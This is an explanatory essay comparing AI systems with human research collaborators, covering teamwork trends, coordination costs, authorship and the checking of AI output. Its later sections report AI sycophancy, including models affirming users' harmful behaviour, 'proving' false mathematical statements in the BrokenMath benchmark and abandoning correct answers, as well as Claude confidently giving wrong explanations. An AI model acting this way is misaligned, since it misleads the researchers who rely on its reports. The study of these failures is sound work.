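# AI systems as research collaborators, compared with human colleagues

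## What research collaborators do, and how teamwork became normal

A research collaborator is anyone or anything that contributes ideas, criticism or labour to a piece of research, whether or not the paper names them as an author. Until recently nearly all collaborators were people, including students, technicians, spouses and colleagues. Large language models (LLMs) now do part of the same work. These are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, code and arguments on request. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, for advanced science and mathematics.

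If a scientist can get ideas, criticism and labour from a machine, what is a human colleague still for? One answer is that an AI partner (an AI system doing work that a human collaborator could have done) offers much the same thing at less cost. Another is that people supply something AI does not. A third is that AI changes how research teams are organised without replacing them. Collaborators do several different things, and knowing what these are helps in choosing between the three answers.

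- A source of ideas proposes a question, a method or an explanation that the other person had not thought of.
- A critic looks for what is wrong, such as a gap in a proof, a badly chosen comparison, or the fact that somebody published the same result in 1987.
- A specialist knows something the others on the project do not. A biologist brings in a statistician.
- An executor runs the experiment, writes the code or cleans the data.
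- A writer drafts the paper, or makes someone else's draft readable.
- Some collaborators mainly free another person's time, by running the laboratory, handling the grant paperwork or, for a good many scientists of the past, keeping the household going.

One person often fills several of these roles. A doctoral student may run experiments and also point out that the hypothesis makes no sense.

The roles fall on both sides of a line between execution and judgement. Execution means carrying out a project that someone has already chosen: experiments, code, data analysis, proofs and drafting. Judgement means choosing the question, directing the work, and deciding whether a result is right and whether it matters. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives an example from theoretical computer science, where Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye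 used the model GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems. The three then validated and refined the results themselves. The model did much of the execution, and the researchers kept the judgement. (There were also still three of them.)

Research productivity is research output per unit of input. The usual example is Moore's law, the pattern by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to the estimate in OpenAI's January report, so productivity by this measure has fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was. Most fields have no output as easy to count as transistors, so economists use papers and citations. These are poor measures, partly because a researcher can split one finding into three papers without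 producing more research.

Economists also distinguish substitutes from complements. AI is a substitute for colleagues if using it lowers the need for them, and a complement if it raises the need. If an ecologist used to ask a statistician for help with every dataset and now asks an LLM, AI has substituted for the statistician. But suppose the quicker analysis lets her study ten forests instead of two, and she now needs more people to measure trees. Then AI is also a complement to the field crew in the same project.

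### The rise of teams

Teamwork was becoming the norm in research long before LLMs. In a 2007 article in *Science*, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. They found that research had been shifting from individuals to teams in nearly all fields, including the arts and humanities. Teams typically received more citations than solo authors, and the gap was growing. Teams had also begun to produce the research with exceptionally high impact, even where solo authors had once dominated.

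Teamwork has become normal even in economics, where a researcher needs no laboratory and can in principle work alone. *The Rise of Research Teams* (Jones 2021) reports that papers with two or more authors made up 19 percent of economics papers in 1960, 44 percent in 2000 and 74 percent in 2018. The share grew by about 0.6 percentage points a year before 2000 and about 1.7 a year afterwards. By 2010 a team was three times as likely as a solo author to write a highly cited paper.

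*Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) finds the same pattern in a longer record of nearly 500,000 economics publications and working papers going back to 1886. The number of authors per paper rose, and larger teams wrote a growing share of the highly cited papers.

Author lists do not include everyone who helped. A solo-authored paper has one named human author, who may have had a great deal of uncredited help. Some of the rise in co-authorship could therefore reflect a change in who gets named as an author, though it is hard to say how much.

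### The burden of knowledge

Jones's explanation for the shift to teamwork is known as the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything, but careers do not lengthen to match. Researchers have responded by both training for longer and specializing more narrowly. The problems worth solving do not become narrower too, so specialists have to combine what they know, and a team is the natural way to do that.

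Suppose a problem draws on ten bodies of knowledge and one person can master five. Two people can solve it. If the problem later draws on thirty, and a person can still master only five, it takes six people, even though nobody has become less able or hard-working.

Six people are also much harder to coordinate than two. Economists use the term "coordination cost" for the time and effort spent finding partners, explaining, meeting, waiting and settling disagreements. A team of six has fifteen working relationships to maintain, compared with one for a pair, and must also divide the credit. Chen and colleagues found that collaboration across institutions declined in the twentieth century, even as the telephone and then email made it cheaper to work with the best partner anywhere, and increased only in the twenty-first. So the cost of contacting a distant colleague was probably never the main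 obstacle.

The burden of knowledge matters for AI because an LLM has, in a sense, read in all thirty areas. If researchers team up mainly because no one person knows enough, a machine that can supply the missing knowledge weakens the reason for having a team. But Jones's account explains why researchers need specialists much better than it explains why they need critics, or someone to do the work.

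### Do teams do better work, or does better work attract teams?

The citation figures do not prove that collaboration improves research, mainly because researchers choose when to collaborate. A promising project attracts partners more easily than a dull one, and a well-known scientist with a large grant has both more co-authors and more readers. Either would give teams a citation lead even if working together added nothing. A paper with five authors also has five people to present it at conferences and cite it in their later work. Settling the question would require randomly assigning the same researchers to work alone or together on similar projects, which does not happen in ordinary careers.

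The threefold advantage in economics also overstates the benefit per person, because it is measured per paper and teams contain more people. Suppose three economists write one paper together, and each spends as much time on it as on a solo paper. If the joint paper is three times as likely to become highly cited, their expected number of highly cited papers is the same as if they had each written one alone. Teams do better per person only if each member spends less time than a solo paper would take, or if the advantage is larger than the number of people on the team.

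Studies of individual researchers are also mixed. Ductor (2015), in the *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics*, reviewed the earlier literature and found no agreement on whether co-authorship and productivity are related. Laband and Tollison (2000) found that journals were more likely to accept co-authored papers. Medoff (2003) found no significant effect of collaboration on research output in economics, and Hollis (2001) found that co-authorship lowered productivity. Ductor also reports that the effect varies significantly between high- and low-productivity researchers.

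The burden-of-knowledge account requires only that some problems have become too broad for one person, which seems hard to deny. It can be true even if some individuals outperform some teams. The claim that a typical scientist does better work with a colleague than alone needs separate evidence.

### Which roles AI fills now

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how scientists use an AI partner. It analyses over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and related tools. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes these tools. Shan works there, Chatterji divides his time between the company and Duke University, and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid contractor. The scientists belonged to a programme that gives researchers at selected universities free access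 to OpenAI's best models. They had applied to join, so they are likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues.

To protect privacy, the researchers saw only the labels that an automated classifier gave the messages for type of activity. The journalist 许 (2026) notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a report for *China Science Daily*, that the researchers therefore could not check the sorting by hand.

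With those reservations, the main result is that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports 28 percent for reading and learning and 27 percent for writing and communication. Writing is plainly one of the collaborator's roles. Reading fits less well because most scientists did most of their reading alone, although asking ChatGPT to explain a method from another field is a bit like asking a specialist.

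About 68 percent of the scientists also used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, though three such messages over the whole study period were enough to count. In roughly seven out of ten messages about ideas, the scientist provided the starting point, either a specific question for ChatGPT to work on (about 35 percent) or an existing idea to improve (about 36 percent). The scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in only about 23 percent, and the classifier could not place the rest. Liao and colleagues add that scientists who were still exploring often asked AI what to investigate, while those developing a particular question more often wanted it refined or evaluated.

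A critic's job is to evaluate ideas, and some scientists use AI for this. 许 reports that more than a quarter of scientists used AI to assess manuscripts, even though many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review.

Execution is harder to measure by counting messages. OpenAI says researchers in the programme use ChatGPT for ideas, knowledge and communication, and Codex, its coding agent, to write code and analyse results. Among the heaviest fifth of users in each field, nearly 7 percent of requests in early summer 2026 were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5 percent for everyone else. Because requests differ enormously in size, a small share of them can contain most of the work. If a heavy user makes 100 requests, and seven would take a person four hours each while the other 93 would take ten minutes each, the seven contain 28 hours of work and the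 93 contain 15.5. Counting messages can therefore make AI look mostly like a reading and writing aid even when most of the work it does is of other kinds.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, offers some evidence that researchers use LLMs for general analysis and coding as well as for manuscripts. It draws on a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of over 600 scientists. Specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures, do different jobs and complement LLMs. A third developer, Anthropic, analyses 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). Much of the evidence on this subject comes from firms that sell the tools, because they hold the usage logs.

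How much of a scientist's time AI frees is the least certain part. The OpenAI team surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at equal quality. The largest estimated gain was in research software, where they thought the same work would take 2.83 times as long without AI, and the smallest was in research management, at 1.35 times. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts these estimates, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse.

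Working with an AI partner also takes time. Scientists followed up after about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise. When they didn't follow up, they may have been satisfied, checked the answer elsewhere or given up on it. People also ask human colleagues to clarify what they meant, but there is no equivalent figure for how often. In the survey, the most common complaint was the time spent checking and correcting output, which 45.4 percent named as a difficulty.

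These counts cannot show whether AI is substituting for anyone, because they do not record what the scientist would have done otherwise. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a paper might otherwise have reread it, dropped the question, or asked a colleague, and only in the last case has a collaborator lost any work.

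## The case that AI can do a collaborator's work at less cost

The case for using AI in place of human collaborators starts with the drawbacks of working with people, who are slow to coordinate, fall out with each other, and want a share of the credit. Good colleagues are also hard to find, and a researcher at a small college has fewer of them nearby than one at a famous university. An AI system supplies many of the same ideas, criticisms and hours of labour, and it is available at any hour. On this view, researchers do better to ask AI than to recruit someone for a growing number of projects.

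To be worth using, AI only has to be better than the help a researcher could actually get, allowing for the time and effort that help takes. It does not have to match an ideal colleague. A mathematician at a small college, for example, cannot call a Fields medallist every time a lemma fails. She may only have an acquaintance who takes two weeks to reply, or nobody to ask.

Economists have measured what teamwork costs, and some scientists now describe AI as they would a colleague. An article from Harvard University (2026) calls ChatGPT a "powerful fifth collaborator" to four physicists, including Andrew Strominger, who were stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a second system, Super Chat, proved it correct after running for 12 hours. In *Claude the scientist(?)*, the neuroscientist Mike Cohen describes treating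 Claude as a postdoc while he studied typing errors in a dataset of 236 million keystrokes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) lists the tasks he gives models, which cover most of what a co-author does: finding references, explaining unfamiliar mathematics, writing code, suggesting approaches, looking for counterexamples and attempting proofs.

Cohen had been thinking about his project for years without starting it. Idrissi has begun working through years of notes he had put aside for "later". In both cases AI seems to have done work that no colleague was doing, which is good evidence that it is useful and available but weak evidence that it replaces anyone.

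The argument also depends on the assumption that research exists mainly to produce knowledge. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, defends a similar view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), arguing that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. Somebody who thinks research is also for training people, or who likes working with friends, will weigh the drawbacks of teamwork differently.

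### Finding a partner

Economists call the effort of finding a suitable partner a search cost. It is hard to measure because many people who meet already wanted to work together. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* by deciding at random who met whom.

The experiment took place during a grant competition at Harvard Medical School in early 2012, which offered awards of $50,000 for new uses of medical imaging. Every application needed at least two investigators, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The experimenters randomly assigned 402 researchers to twelve rooms, where they spent 90 minutes either standing beside a poster of their own idea or reading other people's. Afterwards everybody received a booklet containing all the posters and contact details, so researchers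 who had been in different rooms could still read about each other and had missed only the chance to talk.

Sharing a room raised the chance that a given pair applied together from 0.16 percent to 0.28 percent, an increase of 75 percent. About 6,500 pairs shared a room, so this amounts to roughly eight more pairs applying together, and the result is only just statistically significant. But it came from a single evening, and the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital. The participants belonged to one university system, had money to apply for, and could search an online directory of their colleagues. Strangers at distant universities presumably have a harder time finding collaborators.

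An early version of the study, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, reports a larger effect for people who had already written papers together. This is hard to explain purely by the difficulty of finding collaborators, since former co-authors had already found each other. The evening may have worked partly by getting people to talk about a new project, which a better directory would not do.

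Distance makes collaboration harder. Furman and Gaule (2013), in *A review of economic perspectives on collaboration in science*, cite Christian Catalini's study of a Paris university where asbestos removal forced researchers to move next to neighbours they had not chosen. Laboratories that ended up together collaborated three to five times as much. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaule (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, found that when a low-cost airline opened new routes in the United States, collaborations between scientists at the two ends rose by 30 to 110 percent. The gains were largest for strong scientists with weak local colleagues.

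Those scientists also have the most to gain from an AI partner, which anyone with an account can consult without an introduction or a flight. This is probably the best part of the case, but it is limited because the strongest AI systems are scarce too. OpenAI used an internal model for a mathematical result it announced in May 2026, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), so other mathematicians could not put their own questions to it. If 90 minutes in a room can start a collaboration, universities could also make collaborators easier to find by arranging more such evenings.

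### When to add a partner

Researchers mostly have to find a collaborator only once, but coordination takes effort for as long as the project lasts, and that effort grows faster than the size of the team. A team of six has fifteen working relationships because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the *n*th person to join adds *n* − 1 new ones. This is a worst case, because not every pair needs to talk. If everyone in a team of six deals only with the leader, there are five relationships to maintain, though the leader is in all of them.

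Chen and colleagues found that teams grew over a long record of economics papers. They base their analysis on the assumption that a researcher adds a team member when the gain from that person exceeds the extra effort of coordination. They also assume that each new member takes more effort to coordinate than the last.

Suppose an economist measures everything in hours of her own work. The second person on a project would be worth 40 hours to her, the third 30, the fourth 20 and the fifth 10. Each pair of people costs 8 hours in meetings, emails and waiting. (The numbers are invented.)

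| Person added | Gain in hours | New pairs | Coordination cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 40 | 1 | 8 |
| Third | 30 | 2 | 16 |
| Fourth | 20 | 3 | 24 |
| Fifth | 10 | 4 | 32 |

She stops at a team of three because a fourth person would take up more hours than they save. If an AI partner can do half of what each colleague would have done, the gains from the second through fifth people fall to 20, 15, 10 and 5 hours. The third person now saves less than the 16 hours they take up, so the team shrinks to two. She would work alone only if AI could supply more than four-fifths of what the second person offers, because that person's remaining contribution would then fall below the 8 hours they take up. Under this rule, as AI does more of the work, she first drops the colleagues who were only just worth including and drops her closest collaborator last.

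Under the same rule, AI can instead make the team larger. If AI doesn't change what colleagues contribute but halves coordination time, say by writing the meeting notes and explaining one specialist's work to another, the fourth person adds 12 hours of coordination and contributes 20 hours, so the team grows to four.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that when coordination becomes easier or harder, some teams can shrink while others grow. Chen and colleagues found that the shares of economics papers with one author and with four or more authors both rose during the pandemic, while the share with two or three authors fell. They attribute this to some researchers finding collaboration harder under lockdown and working alone, while others got used to remote work and built larger teams. Cheaper AI collaborators may likewise affect different scientists in different ways.

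The rule also does not account for collaborators who don't do their share. Furman and Gaule list this free-riding among the drawbacks of collaboration, and report that economists had not studied it much but that the anecdotal evidence was strong.

### Waiting, arguing and deferring

When a group meets to think of ideas, it usually produces fewer than the same number of people working separately. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, tested several explanations, including laziness and the fear of looking foolish. They found the most support for blocking, which happens because only one person can speak at a time. While the others wait, they forget their ideas, decide against them or stop thinking of new ones.

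To isolate the effect, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when another group member was talking. Some participants could speak only when nobody else was, and others could ignore the lights. Those who had to wait produced at most about half as many ideas as those who did not, even when they could not hear the others.

An AI partner does not block anyone in this way, because a researcher can type a half-formed thought the moment it occurs to her. But people can also avoid blocking without AI by writing their ideas down alone and pooling the lists afterwards. A fair comparison is with a team that does this, and against such a team AI loses much of this advantage. The experiments also mostly counted ideas, and a research group that needs one good idea may not benefit from having more bad ones.

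Human groups also have conflicts. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), which combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups, found that groups with more personal friction, or more disputes about who should do what, tended to perform worse. Disagreement about the task itself had no consistent link with performance. So an AI partner spares a researcher the harmful kinds of conflict, but she may also lose some harmless and possibly useful arguments about the work.

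Status distorts discussion even when everyone is polite. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, watched small groups solve mathematics problems. In 94 percent of cases, the group's final answer was the first one anyone suggested. Dominant people made more suggestions, and the others thought them more competent than their results justified. A doctoral student who thinks the professor has made a mistake has even more reason to keep quiet.

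She can tell a chatbot that it is wrong without risking her career, but a chatbot's confidence can also mislead people. Cohen printed comments that Claude generated about their project, including a warning that junior researchers often show when they are unsure, while the model usually presents its mistakes in fluent prose and tidy code.

### Dividing the credit

Readers of a paper with three authors can usually tell very little about who had the idea, so hiring and promotion committees have to guess. Furman and Gaule note that a solo author gets 100 percent of the credit, but ask whether each of three authors gets 40, 33 or 20 percent. Researchers start work without knowing how the credit will be divided, and their institutions still do not know once the work is done.

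If three collaborators each receive 40 percent of the credit for a paper, they receive 120 percent between them. Furman and Gaule call this credit arbitrage, and it gives people a reason to add each other's names to papers whether or not they work better together. If each receives only 20 percent, 40 percent of the credit is lost, and some collaborations that would have improved the research will never begin.

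Gender can also bias committees' guesses about who contributed what to a joint paper. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2021) examined tenure decisions for academic economists. Tenure is a permanent post, and committees award it largely on publications. Among economists with comparable records, men were about as likely to receive tenure whether they wrote alone or with others, while women were less likely to receive it the more of their work they had co-authored. These records cannot rule out that the men and women had contributed differently to their joint papers, so the researchers also ran two experiments that removed this possibility, and again found bias in how people assigned credit for group work.

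Other contributors are never named as authors, as happened to many scientists' wives. In *Women Are Credited Less in Science than Men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) compared university records of who had worked on 9,778 research teams with the names on the teams' articles and patents. Women were 13 percent less likely than men to be named on their team's articles and 58 percent less likely to be named on its patents.

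An AI collaborator doesn't need a job or tenure. If a woman writes a paper with Claude instead of with a senior man, the tenure committee can't give him the credit. This seems like an advantage, and it could be a large one for people whom committees routinely undervalue.

A researcher who uses AI instead of a coauthor gets sole credit only as long as committees assume that a paper with one name on it was one person's work. Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that they stop assuming this. Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if a human did it by hand. The author would keep credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result. Most of these are matters of judgement, and execution would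 count for very little.

One problem with the proposal is that standard tools keep improving, so a proof that deserved credit when its author began it could deserve none by the time a committee read it. Committees would also have to guess again, this time about how much of a paper was the person's work and how much was the machine's. The bias that Sarsons and colleagues found could return in that guess. Even though the machine has no ambition, a committee could still assume that a man directed his AI and a woman relied on hers.

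Using AI can also deprive people outside the project of credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles for using AI in mathematical research, warns that models trained on published work often fail to cite the work they draw on. A human co-author who borrows a lemma usually knows where it came from, and if not, a referee may. With an AI collaborator, the person who loses credit may be someone the researchers don't know, whose paper was in the training data.

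### Who signs the paper

The Declaration appeared on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to Leiden University (2026), 16 researchers from 15 universities published it. It reserves authorship for humans, and one of the values it aims to protect is that results have specific authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness.

In May, OpenAI was the only author named on a paper announcing a mathematical result. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved on the result in his own paper, and Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity, wondered who should be listed as authors if the two papers were merged. His best answer was Sawin and OpenAI. He thought the problem would go away once OpenAI released the model, because it would then be a tool. A mathematician who solved a problem with it, even with a single prompt,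 would disclose its role without making OpenAI a co-author. On this view, whether a company or a person is the author of the same proof could depend on whether the model has been released.

In August OpenAI released ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a statement on attribution that Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces. The company argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent its origin. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and written versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. One of the Declaration's authors, whom the blog quotes anonymously, thought it clever and "extremely political" to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs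 commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reports further objections to how the company released the results.

According to Silicon Reckoner, several mathematicians have not signed the Declaration because they believe that an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be named as its author.

Some publishers allow neither companies nor AI systems as authors. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, requires each author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. It does not allow collective authorship, so a company cannot be listed either. The preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers before publication, does not accept AI systems as co-authors. Because of this rule, Cohen put the manuscript of his typing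 study on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. He felt it would be wrong to sign alone after all that Claude had contributed.

The usual defence of the rules is accountability. Cohen can answer for an error found in his paper two years from now, but Claude cannot. A reader of Silicon Reckoner replied in the comments that this only shows an AI should not be the *sole* author. ACM already makes every human author responsible for the whole paper, so a human could vouch for the machine's part, and the author list would give a more accurate record of who did what. The reply seems right about accountability, but it does not address the other purpose of an author list, which is to give credit, and credit is of no use to Claude.

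Authorship has never followed a fixed principle. Another Silicon Reckoner post describes how large physics experiments decided who counted as an author. In 1988, years before their particle detector had measured anything, a team at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, and that the first paper should include the engineers too.

While the argument about names continues, many mathematicians add a sentence saying what AI they used. The share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, when 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

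*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examines what mathematics papers disclose about AI use. De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened all 152 papers that appeared in two areas of mathematics during one week of September and emailed each paper's authors. About 35 percent of the papers reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 5 percent reported only other uses such as language editing, and 4 percent stated that no AI was used. The remaining 56 percent had no statement. De Bie thinks the figures understate actual use. Some authors refuse on principle to name the model they used.

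Researchers outside mathematics may be more reluctant to disclose their use of AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 included a disclosure that AI writing tools were used. Even among the papers suspected of involving such tools, only one in 40 included a disclosure. These figures are not directly comparable with those for mathematics, because the study covers a longer period and concerns writing. Still, 70 percent of the journals had clear rules on the matter, which their authors mostly ignored.

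In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed AI disclosures, and De Bie reports that the publisher Springer plans to require disclosures by the end of the year. De Bie advises authors to state which models they used, which theorems or sections the models helped with, and whether the models explored, proved or reviewed. Few papers describe their human authors' contributions in as much detail, so if the practice spreads, readers may know more about what the AI did than about what a human coauthor did.

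### What an AI partner costs

The main reply to the whole argument is that an AI partner also takes work to coordinate with, because researchers must explain the project and check whether its results, proofs, citations and code are correct. The scientists in OpenAI's survey complained about checking more than about anything else.

The time in Cohen's project went into many quick rounds of work with Claude and into checking its results. To keep himself involved, he used Claude in a web browser, so it wrote code and he ran it and reported the results back. At one stage Claude reported that people held a key for about 85 milliseconds less before making an error. That figure was a mean, and the median barely differed. A small number of unusual events, caused by keyboard mechanics, had lowered the mean. Cohen noticed because he looked at the full distribution instead of the summary. When he raised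 related doubts, Claude twice gave him a confident explanation that was wrong.

After all the checking, Cohen was not sure that the work had gone any faster than it would have without AI. He adds that he would also have had to check a student's work, and that mentoring students almost always slows research down. But time spent on a human colleague can save time later. A student who has learned to look at distributions will do it next time, and a colleague of ten years needs very little explained. Claude will not remember the project, so a researcher who returns to it has to supply the context again. In the economist's example, the 8 hours she spends on a human partner may fall to 4 on their next paper, while the time spent briefing and checking an AI partner falls mainly when someone releases a better model.

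Researchers can hand some of the checking to other models. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three of them, asks what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He finds their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. If each of three models missed one wrong step in five, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same step less than one time in a hundred. If they all had the same blind spots, the rate would stay at one in five however many models he asked.

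Some of the work also falls on people who never chose to use AI. The editors who introduce Kretschmer's essay observe that AI has made papers easy to produce, but that refereeing them still takes a lot of work. A researcher choosing between an AI and a human collaborator has little reason to count the referee's time. A human co-author would have read the paper before it was submitted, but without one, the first person to read it closely may be an unpaid referee.

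Mathematics has a partial remedy in Lean, which lets a computer check a proof of any length. The Leiden Declaration points out that somebody must still confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem the paper claims to prove, but that is usually much less work than refereeing the proof. A neuroscientist with 236 million keystrokes to analyze has no equivalent, because Lean can verify that a median follows from a list of numbers but not whether he should be looking at the median.

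## The case that human colleagues supply what AI does not

Defenders of human colleagues say that some of the explaining, waiting and arguing involved in working with people is useful, while advocates of AI see these as drawbacks. A colleague who is slow to agree may have noticed a mistake, and a student who needs everything explained this year can do the work herself next year.

Daniel Hook uses a taxi ride to argue for this view in *The Waymo effect*. Hook is chief scientific officer of the publishing group Holtzbrinck, and in 2026 he went to San Francisco to compare notes on AI with Susan Winslow, who runs the group's education company. They met in person because the kind of thinking they wanted to do is, he writes, "stubbornly difficult to do over video calls". Each of them also rode in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, and loved it. Both are introverts, and the car spared them from having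 to make conversation. They later saw the irony of enjoying this on a long trip they had made in order to talk.

Hook uses "the Waymo effect" to describe how people come to prefer their own company when a technology removes the friction of dealing with others. He thinks AI is quietly making research less collaborative in this way and that research leaders should worry. He found the Waymo rides wonderful, so his concern is not that the technology works badly. If he is right, better AI partners will make the problem worse, because skipping a conversation with a colleague will be more pleasant and nobody will notice what it would have produced.

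A taxi ride is weak evidence about laboratories, and Hook still travelled to see Winslow. Author lists are better evidence, but so far the findings are mixed. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, analysed over 300 million works in 26 fields and found that the decades-long decline in solo authorship had halted. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, reports that larger research teams and AI tend to go together. Neither finding covers nearby colleagues who give advice without expecting authorship, and they may be the first people introverted researchers stop visiting once they have a chatbot.

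Losing a human colleague matters only if she offered something AI does not. The case for human colleagues depends on five claims: they make different mistakes from one's own, they disagree and can refuse to go along, they know things nobody has written down, they learn from the work, and they are accountable for the result.

### Different mistakes

A critic helps by catching errors the author missed, so a colleague who finds fewer errors overall than an AI can still help more. Suppose a hypothetical draft contains 100 errors and its author finds 80 of them. A colleague would find only 60 of the 100, but his misses are unrelated to hers, so he finds 12 of the 20 she missed and leaves 8. An AI would find 80 of the 100, but it tends to overlook the same errors she does. If it finds only half of the 20 she missed, it leaves 10.

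An AI partner might share a researcher's blind spots because its training data include the literature she learned from. It also usually works from her description of the problem. If she describes the experiment wrongly, it may reason correctly from that wrong description. A colleague can be misled in the same way, but he can also look at the equipment himself.

Consulting a second model helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

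Human colleagues also make correlated errors. Two economists from the same doctoral programme have read the same textbooks, and people often choose co-authors who already agree with them. A fair comparison would require measuring how often a scientist and her usual collaborator make the same mistake, which is much harder than measuring the answers of 350 models. The claim is most convincing for colleagues from other fields, but they are also the hardest to find.

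### Disagreement

A colleague can tell a researcher that her idea is bad and, if she persists, leave the project. AI systems, by contrast, have a reputation for agreeing with their users against the evidence, a tendency researchers call "sycophancy".

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users is strong in personal conversations. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* which found that LLMs were 49 percent more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. According to Stanford University (2026), whose computer scientists ran the study, the chatbots affirmed users' behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal. Participants still preferred the agreeable models, which gives a company that wants returning customers a reason to keep its models agreeable.

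Advice about a quarrel with a friend may be a poor guide to research. Mathematics is a better test, because a false statement stays false however confident the user is. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used an LLM to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false claims. One original problem was to find all the functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function satisfies it, when none does. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the alterations, leaving 501 false statements.

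The team then asked eleven models to prove them. It counted an answer as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a "proof". For the 318 problems that were originally proof problems, it also checked whether each model could solve the original. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers for four of the models.

| Model | All 501 statements | Proof problems, original solved | Proof problems, original not solved |
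|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Grok 4 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

Most of the models were much more likely to accept a false claim when they could not solve the original problem. This is discouraging for research, where the problems are still unsolved.

It is less clear whether the models were deferring to the user or had failed to recognize that the statements were false. To test this, Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to *disprove* the same statements, and it tried 97.7 percent of the time. They conclude that the model follows the user's framing. But trying to disprove a statement is easier than succeeding, and a problem that begins "Prove that" implies that the claim is true. Students taking an exam make the same assumption, and it would help to know how many of them would be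 misled by these statements.

Some failures look more like inattention than flattery. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a collection of experts' grades of AI proofs in university-level mathematics, includes an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. The model o3-deep-research did all the work needed to show that the statement was false, but failed to notice and asserted that it was correct. Given a false claim about networks, GPT-5 Pro recognised the problem but then offered a proof of a different false claim.

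Models also sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions in which models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases. The test recorded sycophancy in 58.2 percent of cases, but that figure also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

Researchers can reduce an AI partner's sycophancy by telling it to be critical, but nothing Petrov and colleagues tried eliminated the problem. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check a statement before proving it cut its sycophancy rate by 34.4 percentage points. Warning Qwen3-4B about sycophancy and having it repeatedly check its own work lowered its rate from 55.5 to 32.1 percent.

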